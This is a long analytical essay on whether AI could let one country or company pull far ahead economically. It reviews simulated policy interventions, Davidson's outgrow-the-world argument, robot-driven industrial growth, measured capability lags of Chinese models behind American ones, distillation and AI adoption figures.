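Denial works much better than containment because nearly all the runs without an explosion depend on the hardware-reinvestment loop, and denial weakens every part of that loop. Containment acts mainly on deployment. When hardware is the limiting factor, neither $\rho$ nor $\lambda_z$ affects whether the gap widens, so two of containment's three changes have almost no effect.

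The 92.8% is less decisive than it sounds, because it comes from only about 80 runs and counts a run as a success if the gap merely stays below a hundredfold until the simulation ends. Without intervention, the median explosion-free run crosses that threshold 5.5 years before the end, so a six-year delay would make it a success. Strong denial also kept the gap below fiftyfold in 85.5% of cases, but a follower within that limit could still have only a fortieth of the leader's income. Sytsma does not report how many gaps began to close.

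The 11.5% may be too pessimistic, because even strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by only 0.06, and $\lambda_x$ can be as high as 0.50. Denial can therefore remove the explosion only in runs where it was already weak. A policy that slowed the leader's research much more might work better, though it is hard to say how a follower could do that.

The test also assumes that the follower loses nothing by cutting off a much larger economy, that the leader does not retaliate or find other suppliers, and that nobody relaxes the measures for the rest of the 20 years.

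### Which followers have that much leverage?

In the test, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income restricts the leader. Real export controls on AI have mostly gone in the other direction. The United States has blocked sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022 (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). If the United States is the leader, these controls slow the follower's hardware growth and would help widen the gap in the model, so the 92.8% figure is not evidence for them.

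The controls would fit the test better if China were the leader. Sytsma suggests that China might gain an advantage through large-scale deployment and construction even without the best models, and the United States would then be the follower trying to limit it. But a country can lead in one area and trail in another, whereas his test has a single leader that is already five times as rich as the follower.

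China is the follower with the clearest leverage over the United States. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, describes how a country with a near-monopoly on refining can exert power by granting or refusing export licences. China did this in April 2025, when it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which chip and car makers need. Ganglani says the resulting shortages threatened production at American and European factories.

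So far China has used this leverage mainly to bargain for lower tariffs, which falls short of full-stack denial. It widened the controls in October 2025, paused the new measures a month later after a summit, and has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also suspended a general ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January, though its ban on sales to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

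Keeping the controls in place would also encourage the leader to find alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the United States depends heavily on Asia for chip fabrication, memory and packaging. Losing those supplies would therefore hurt at once, but over time restrictions lead to stockpiling, substitution and new domestic industries. Sytsma's test doesn't include this adjustment, so a shortage in its fifteenth year does as much damage as one in its first.

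Most other followers have far less to withhold. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and nearly every other country gets such AI through foreign cloud services. Taiwan and South Korea are partial exceptions because they make essential chips, but their manufacturers depend on imported equipment and materials. A coalition might hold enough of the supply chain to restrict a leader. Sytsma's model has only two blocs, so it cannot show whether such a coalition would form or which side these countries would take.

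### Is it better to act early or to act hard?

Sytsma concludes that "early intervention dominates stronger intervention later" for both explosions and accumulation. His results clearly support a narrower claim, that a policy of a given strength works better if it starts when the gap is smaller. Against explosions, for example, strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if it starts early, but 11.5% of the time if it starts at a fivefold gap.

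The broader claim does not fit the explosion-free runs. In those runs, strong denial succeeds 92.8% of the time at a fivefold gap, and Sytsma describes its success rate as "relatively flat" across the early starting points. To support his conclusion, weak denial would have to succeed more than 92.8% of the time at a smaller gap, and he reports no such result.

His flywheel example, in which hardware soon becomes the limiting factor, shows how much strength can matter. The table below applies his three levels of denial to it, assuming fast capital. (These are calculations from his equations.)

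| Denial | Yearly growth of the logarithmic gap | Years from twofold to hundredfold | Years from fivefold to hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 12 | 7 |
| Weak | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| Medium | 6% | 34 | 19 |
| Strong | 0.6% | Over 300 | About 180 |

A follower that starts weak denial at a twofold gap is a hundred times poorer than the leader 18 years later. If it instead waits another five or six years, until the gap is fivefold, and then applies strong denial, the gap almost stops growing. In this case, strong denial works much better than weak denial even when it starts later, though starting it early would be better still.

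Sytsma says early action works better because the feedback loops are weaker at first. But in his equations, the parameters that set the strength of the loops never change, so a policy strong enough to reverse the gap would do so however large the gap was. Early action helps because the gap has further to grow before it reaches a hundredfold, and the simulation may end before then.

The model leaves out a better argument for acting early. A follower with half the leader's income probably has more customers, suppliers and allies to use as leverage than one with a fifth of it. If strong denial is possible only while the follower is still fairly rich, the follower has to act early.

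But a follower that acts early will sometimes act against a lead that was going to fade, since such a lead can at first look almost the same as one that will keep growing. In more than half of the explosion-free runs, the gap would eventually have closed without any intervention. The intervention test cannot measure the consequences of acting against a fading lead, because Sytsma applied it only to runs he already knew would reach a hundredfold gap.

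## Could one country outgrow all the others?

An economy eight times as large as another will still be eight times as large in a century if both grow at the same rate. If the larger one grows two percentage points a year faster, the ratio between them takes 35 years to double and about 230 years to rise a hundredfold. To outgrow the rest of the world within a few decades, a country would need a much larger growth advantage, or one that keeps increasing.

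Under superexponential growth, the advantage does keep increasing. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson illustrates this with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start and $k$ is a constant. A country on this path grows at the rate $kY$, so its growth rate doubles whenever its output does. With $k$ at 0.01, a country of size 1 starts out growing at 1% a year and a country of size 2 at 2%:

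| Year | Smaller country | Larger country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 45 | 1.8 | 20 | 11 |
| 49 | 2.0 | 100 | 51 |

The smaller country's growth speeds up throughout, but it loses ground because it is 50 years behind on the same path, and later 50-year stretches of that path contain more growth. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so the equation can only describe a period before some physical limit takes hold.

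In another example from Davidson, a country has 50% more output than its rival, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times its rival's. The leader needs only to be bigger at the start, whereas in RAND's model it pulls away by learning from the AI it uses.

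The equation is an extreme choice, though. If each doubling of output raised the growth rate by 19% instead of 100%, and the smaller country again started at 1% a year, the ratio would reach 6 after about 220 years instead of 40.

### Robots that build robots

If AI could do all cognitive work and control robots well enough to do the physical work too, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. Growth could compound this way through factory production, without runaway improvement in software.

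This loop alone makes the economy grow at a fast but constant rate. Growth accelerates only if technology also improves as the economy gets larger, for example because a larger economy can afford more AI engineers and its manufacturers learn from building more machines. If each doubling of the machine stock made machines 10% more productive, the growth rate would rise by about 10% per doubling.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast the steady version could go. He took the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, replaced the workers with robots and chips, and calculated how quickly such an economy could reproduce itself. Physical output would double about once a year with no new technology. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks of round-the-clock work. If people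 consumed half the output, it would still double every 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* allows production methods to adapt to robots and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

Yearly doubling is still exponential growth, so a leader gains only by starting earlier. As Binder notes, a two-year head start means four times the production, and the ratio stays at four once the follower grows just as fast. The change to fast growth would also take a while, because there are almost no robots at the start. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time.

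Many economists doubt that anything like this will happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists considered a "rapid" scenario in which robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people by 2030. Their median forecast for US growth under that scenario was 3.5% a year in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. They pointed out that power plants and robot factories take years to build, and that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity. Even at 7%, Davidson's 14-year lead would make the leader only 2.7 times as large. In the full working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist.

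The theoretical case for doubting that one country could outgrow all the others rests on weak links, the tasks that hold back production until machines can do them. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate the effect of weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they find that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

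Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That is a little over four doublings, so at his pace engineers would have only four or five years to automate the most difficult tasks. He also counts steel, machines and robots rather than gross domestic product (GDP), which might rise much less as manufactured goods became cheap. His measure is arguably more relevant to rivalry between countries. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggested that advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double every year, though probably not hard enough to prevent fairly fast growth.

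### Trade and the half-of-the-world threshold

What follows assumes superexponential growth. Davidson's equation treats each country as if it used only its own output. If countries trade freely, growth depends on the output of the whole trading bloc, so the larger bloc grows faster. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

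Trade alone probably won't get it there. If a country with a quarter of world output stopped trading, its share would shrink until it was negligible, so it can't credibly threaten to reject a deal that keeps everyone's share the same. The threshold also depends on every country having equally good technology. If better technology doubled the leader's $k$, a third of world output would be enough.

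Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, roughly as Britain's did, the United States would produce about 72% of world output. The same gain would give China two thirds.

The analogy is loose. Britain took four centuries and began as a tiny part of the world economy, and even at 8% it was far from a majority. But the United States could reach half without an eightfold gain, because tripling its output relative to everyone else's would be enough. That would take 11 years if it grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, and 55 years if it grew 2 points faster.

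A bloc of countries could start at the threshold today. Davidson counts the United States at 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%. Without Australia, the bloc would lose its majority.

### Nobody makes everything

No country can make advanced chips alone. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print them, and if the United States were cut off from ASML, it would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. In that case, a country that had more than half of world output before would still have more than half afterwards, and could go on to outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell.

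A threefold loss matters less the faster an economy grows. An economy growing at 3% a year needs 37 years to make it up, which no government would accept, but one that doubles every year needs only 19 months. Davidson thinks a country might well accept the shorter delay, or threaten to separate to get a trade deal that let it pull ahead anyway.

Davidson assumes that both sides suffer equally, which is doubtful when the rest of the world includes ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output and the others lost only one third of theirs, the leader's share would fall to 43%, below the threshold. Davidson later said that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

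### Why competing firms would spread the technology

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. For example, OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Companies that sell access to a model also let customers train other models on its output.

To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. Suppose an American company can sell a robot design to a German manufacturer for a billion dollars. German engineers would also learn how such robots work, which would lower America's share of future world output. The seller gets the billion and bears almost none of that loss. If it refuses, an American or Chinese competitor will take the deal. In principle, Washington could allow only sales that made the buyer's country pay for what its engineers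 learned, but officials would have to work out that price for every deal.

Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, which would make everyone poorer in the short run, including the leader. He doubts that Americans would support shutting out other democracies. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also block diffusion, using obedient AI systems to run the government and control trade. Davidson is least sure of this part of his argument.

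A state that already directs its companies would find the coordination easier. One possibility raised on Forethought's podcast with Davidson and William MacAskill is that authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still build out industry fastest.

Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He repeated his earlier argument that leaks and copying would not speed up along with the technology, and added that the leader's products would be obsolete by the time engineers elsewhere had taken them apart. Davidson replied that copying starts with more clues than inventing does, so AI should speed up copying at least as much. Kokotajlo was assuming that followers would lack comparable AI, whereas Davidson was picturing a Europe that used American AI alongside Chinese AI six months behind it. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed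 up almost as much as invention if followers had comparable AI of their own.

Kokotajlo's case depends on an intelligence explosion, in which six months is a huge gap. He thought even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world after a six-month head start, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. In a gradual takeoff, followers would have decent AI while the leader was still building its factories, so Davidson's view seems to fit better.

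### Who gains from the factories abroad?

Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI that can only think is worth much more when combined with them. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for this business, they might have to leave most of the gains to the German firms, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of them.

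Kokotajlo answered that European colonisers also built factories, mines and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often through peaceful trade, and that this did not make the hosts powerful. Davidson called the analogy chilling but pointed out that the output would count as German GDP and the German government could tax it. Kokotajlo accepted that a host with the power to tax would get a substantial share.

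A factory's output counts toward the GDP of the country where it stands, but its profit goes to its owner. Suppose an American company's German factory adds €100 million of value a year, of which €60 million goes to German workers. With a 25% tax on the remaining €40 million, Germany keeps €70 million. If robots replace the workers and the company keeps their pay as profit, the same tax leaves Germany with €25 million, and the company has €75 million to reinvest wherever it likes. Full automation therefore makes the host country much more dependent on its power to tax. Germany has that power, which India lacked under British rule, and could also require local ownership, but it would have to bargain with a company that might build its next factory elsewhere.

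### Would the winners split again?

Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first bloc.

He doubts that this would stop a determined leader. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away. A bloc's members might also use AI to make binding promises, or take the risk, as people who stage coups do.

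The worry seems more serious for the bloc he considers most likely. The United States supplies 25 of that bloc's 50.5 percentage points, just under half, so a small further gain would let it outgrow its own allies, who would have to trust it not to. One reader of Forethought's summary thought people should be careful about contrasting the United States with authoritarian countries at all, given some of the Trump administration's statements and actions.

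### Claiming the Sun's energy

Davidson also argues that a country could seize resources that nobody owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest could in principle produce a billion times as much, if it had the raw materials.

Such a claim could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is ahead. Once technology reaches its limits, the others catch up and the lead disappears. But if the country has meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's energy, it keeps that share even when everyone has the same technology.

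It is less clear whether a claim could also create dominance. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if its rivals saw the danger and raced to claim a share. It would get nearly everything only if early arrivals could shut out later ones. Davidson finds that plausible but leaves the question open. Kokotajlo expects whoever builds the spacecraft to decide who owns what.

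Davidson's argument about space fits poorly with his claim that economic growth is a route to dominance that breaks no international norms, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating any part of outer space. The argument also depends on very fast growth. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, which would take 30 years at Binder's pace of one doubling a year but about 700 years at 3% annual growth.

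### Could a single company do it?

A company would have one advantage over a country, because it can decide for itself which sales to refuse. In Davidson's sketch, the first company to automate AI research gets a temporary monopoly on the best AI, then extends it by buying up most of the world's computing power, lobbying the government or even sabotaging its rivals. It would then control almost all of the world's cognitive labour, but would still need more than half of the world's machines and buildings, which are worth about $400 trillion in total.

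No company could buy that much. Davidson generously supposes that one acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its equipment would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion by the end of that time. He thinks a company could conceivably manage this but probably wouldn't, partly because a government would have strong national security reasons to step in.

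Soon after publication he added that the company seemed more likely to succeed if the nine months began at the end of an intelligence explosion in software, when its AI would be much better at designing robots. The company would not have this advantage in a gradual takeoff. He estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the company would have to keep its monopoly for more than eight and a half years to succeed, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

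## Are followers catching up in AI capability and use?

Davidson's leading country would have to stop others from copying to outgrow the world, and so far nobody has managed that in AI. For most of 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about four to eight months. Most of these Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so other countries need not be much further behind than China. The figures for the gap in AI use are much worse.

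### How test scores become months

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows a method from school exams. It treats each AI model as a student with ability $\theta$ and each task as a question with difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI estimates model ability and test difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It can then find an American model about as able as the Chinese one and count the months between their releases.

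CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro, a model from DeepSeek, in the spring. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, and included some that developers could not have tuned their models to. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, so a follower often looks closest to the leader on those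 tests.

The same gap in capability can also be counted as different numbers of months. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. It compares those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months.

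A follower's lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each one is four months behind the leader at release. The company's lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. Most headlines about a vanishing lead come out on release day, when the lag is smallest.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored about 139 on Epoch AI's capability index, above OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, and below o1, then one month old. The gap seems to have grown again after that. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model CAISI had tested earlier. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese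 models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Several teams have measured the gap since then. Epoch AI lists its successive estimates in *Open-weight models*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Beijing company, formerly called Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks only at cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*.

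| Published | Evaluator | Follower and field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, overall | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
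| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The evaluators disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its count the followers gained two or three months, while Epoch's overall average gap grew by a month. AISI also found a somewhat longer gap when a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, which is closer to real work than answering a short exam question.

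Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, caused the most excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on people's preferences, at 40% lower cost. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought K3 had cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

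K3's results were too uneven to support that. The Decoder reported that K3 ranked first in designing the visible parts of websites but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, where some American models came close to 90%. Even on the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). K3 was also well below the newest American models in cyber skills, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

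A gap in percent can be even more misleading than one in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, but almost any two good models are that close on easy tests. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on a set of high-school competition problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 97.7%. On a test of building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

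The gap has probably widened for now. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after all the measurements in the table. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, but it probably has not closed the gap, because the company built it on an existing model of modest size while its next flagship ran late. Comparing new scores with old ones will take some care, because Epoch changed how it calculates the index in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

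The evidence supports a fairly steady lag of four to eight months since 2025 better than it supports steady catch-up. The swings from one release to the next are about as large as any trend. If the leaders are speeding up, a steady lag in months means a growing gap in capability. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars accelerating on a motorway ramp, which stay a few seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If the leaders gain 14 points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If their pace has nearly doubled, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, the same lag is a gap of about 13 points.

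### Models that nobody outside can use

These comparisons mostly cover released models, and companies use their best systems internally before selling them. If an American company works with a new model for two months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, the true gap is two months longer than the visible one. This matters most for research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one before anyone can copy it.

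Mythos Preview is one of the few withheld models whose abilities have been measured. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its cyber skills. In CAISI's July tests, its lead over publicly available models was large in one skill and small or absent in most others. It scored 57% at building exploits, against 41% for the best publicly available model. But it was only slightly ahead on the two software engineering tests, and GPT-5.5 beat it on another cyber test and on graduate science questions.

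The lead also did not last long. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that by September an American developer had found a new Z.ai model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. That is a five-month lag, even against a model the public could not use. The committees, which want tighter restrictions, and the developer, which competes with Z.ai, both have reasons to stress how close China is. Still, the lag is close to Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills in general.

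Chinese companies also have unreleased models, though a company that competes by giving its models away has less reason to withhold one. Counting unreleased models probably adds a few months to the American lead, and more in fields that American companies consider dangerous.

### Falling prices

Followers also benefit because the price of any given level of AI performance falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of this fall that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance. On MATH 500, another set of mathematics problems, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year. At that rate, a buyer who waits six months pays about a fifth of the original price, and one who waits two years pays less than 1%.

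Hardware requirements are also falling. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

When last year's AI models get cheaper, a hospital or tax office that needs only a certain standard of work benefits greatly. A rival that wants to match the leader benefits much less, because the newest models do not necessarily get cheaper too.

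Low prices also encourage companies in the leading country to adopt the follower's technology. The House committees found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. However, CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on only five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

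### How followers get the knowledge

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can produce with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return home, practice environments bought from American suppliers, and distillation.

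In distillation, a follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers show how to do things that the follower's researchers might have needed months to work out. Distillation is hard to block because the questions can look like those of any paying customer. The House committees say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to hide what they were doing.

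Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, but analysts say this is not the only reason the gap is narrowing. Chinese companies have also become more efficient, partly because they have less computing power. Distillation is unlikely to be the full explanation, since a model trained only to imitate another should rarely beat it, and the Chinese model K3 beat every American model at one kind of coding.

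American companies and officials are now trying to close this channel. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely. A one-year gap would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each release came as close to the frontier as before.

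The details come from unnamed people close to the companies, who might want to blame Washington for a late product. If they are right, copying has supplied a substantial part of Chinese progress. That would fit Gan's distinction between how far behind a follower is and how long it would take to catch up if the leader stopped. tilmanr and Schaeffer make a similar point when they ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If China depended heavily on American models, it would take longer to catch up than a six-month lag suggests.

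Other channels are harder to control. Leading American companies publish less about their methods than they once did, but their announcements still help rivals, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Stealing a model's weights would be the most valuable form of espionage, since it would let anyone with enough chips close the whole gap almost immediately.

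Downloadable weights are the most open channel, and nobody can recall them once they are public. But Chinese developers or Beijing might restrict access to new models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House committees. If that happened, companies and poorer countries that rely on Chinese models could keep the old ones but would fall further behind each year.

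### How many people use AI

About 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%. The United States, which makes most of the best models, came 21st with 31.3%. These figures are the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period (Digital Watch, *Worldwide AI adoption surges, new report shows*). Microsoft estimates them from anonymous data on its own products, scaled up to each country's population.

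In a January paper, the White House Council of Economic Advisers saw "clear leaders" among countries in AI investment, performance and adoption. Most of the countries that lead in adoption, by Microsoft's figures, do not lead in investment or performance. The council also noted that many such measures double every few months, so any ranking is soon out of date.

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is widening. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in late 2025, and by early 2026 the share had risen to 27.5%. In the rest of the world, it rose from about 14.2%, a figure implied by the global averages, to 15.4%. The gap grew from about 10.5 percentage points to 12.1.

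A widening gap in percentage points could mean only that poorer countries started later. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so the gap between an early and a late starter on the same curve widens before it narrows. On the standard version of that curve, the odds of use, $p/(1-p)$, grow at the same constant rate in both places. In these data, the odds grew by about 16% in the North and 10% elsewhere. A late start alone doesn't explain that difference, although a single quarter of estimated data is weak evidence for a trend.

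### The United States and China

China's government treats wide use of AI as a goal in its own right. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It wants AI devices, such as phones and computers, and AI agents, software that acts for its user, to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Progress is hard to judge because the target combines devices with agents, and buying a phone with built-in AI is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory around AI.

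The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36.5% of the population and roughly twice as many as six months earlier. That share is higher than the one Microsoft found in the United States nine months later, but the two were measured differently. The Chinese figure comes from a survey, while Microsoft's comes from its own software. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage in China is limited and its estimates there are less certain. The figures show that hundreds of millions of people in China use AI, but they are too different to show which country is ahead.

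Official figures for firms have similar problems. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The US Census Bureau found just under 10% in August 2025. Europe had not overtaken America; the figures differ because Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI least, whereas the Census Bureau includes them and asked only about the previous two weeks. China may be stronger in factories than in offices. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey's results were favourable to Chinese AI in the physical world.

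### Trying AI and relying on it

In all these figures, a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. Comin and Mestieri's history of earlier technologies suggests that this difference in intensity of use matters more than any other distinction, because poor countries got new technologies with shorter and shorter delays but fell further behind in how intensively they used them.

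AI shows signs of following the same pattern. In Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, Canada's share of Claude use was 2.9 times its share of the world's working-age people, and India's was 0.27 times, so use per working-age person was about eleven times as high in Canada. Microsoft's count of users shows a ratio of less than two between richer and poorer countries. The comparison is imperfect because Claude is one fairly expensive product, which Anthropic does not offer in China, and Indians may prefer cheaper ones. But people's choice of chatbot is unlikely to explain all of a difference that large.

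The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is probably widening, both in how many people use AI and in how much they do with it, though the evidence is stronger for the number of users. It is unknown whether the gap between the United States and China is widening or narrowing.

A difference in productivity would be more convincing evidence, but it is too early to see one. Filippucci and colleagues project gains that are all below one percentage point a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons, so a difference between countries would take several years to show up clearly. Current models may also be less useful at work than their test scores suggest. In November, Epoch AI gave six of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

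Under the same projections, making less use of AI appears to matter more at present than getting models late. If AI adds 0.95 percentage points a year to growth, a country that gets every model six months late but uses it fully is less than 0.5% poorer than it would be without the delay. If it instead gets models on the day of release but benefits only half as much from them, it loses about another 0.5% every year.

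## Does being ahead in AI pay for a growing lead in hardware?

China's best models are only months behind America's, but its stock of AI computing power is about a seventh the size. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States. About 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the other 18% is in the rest of the world.

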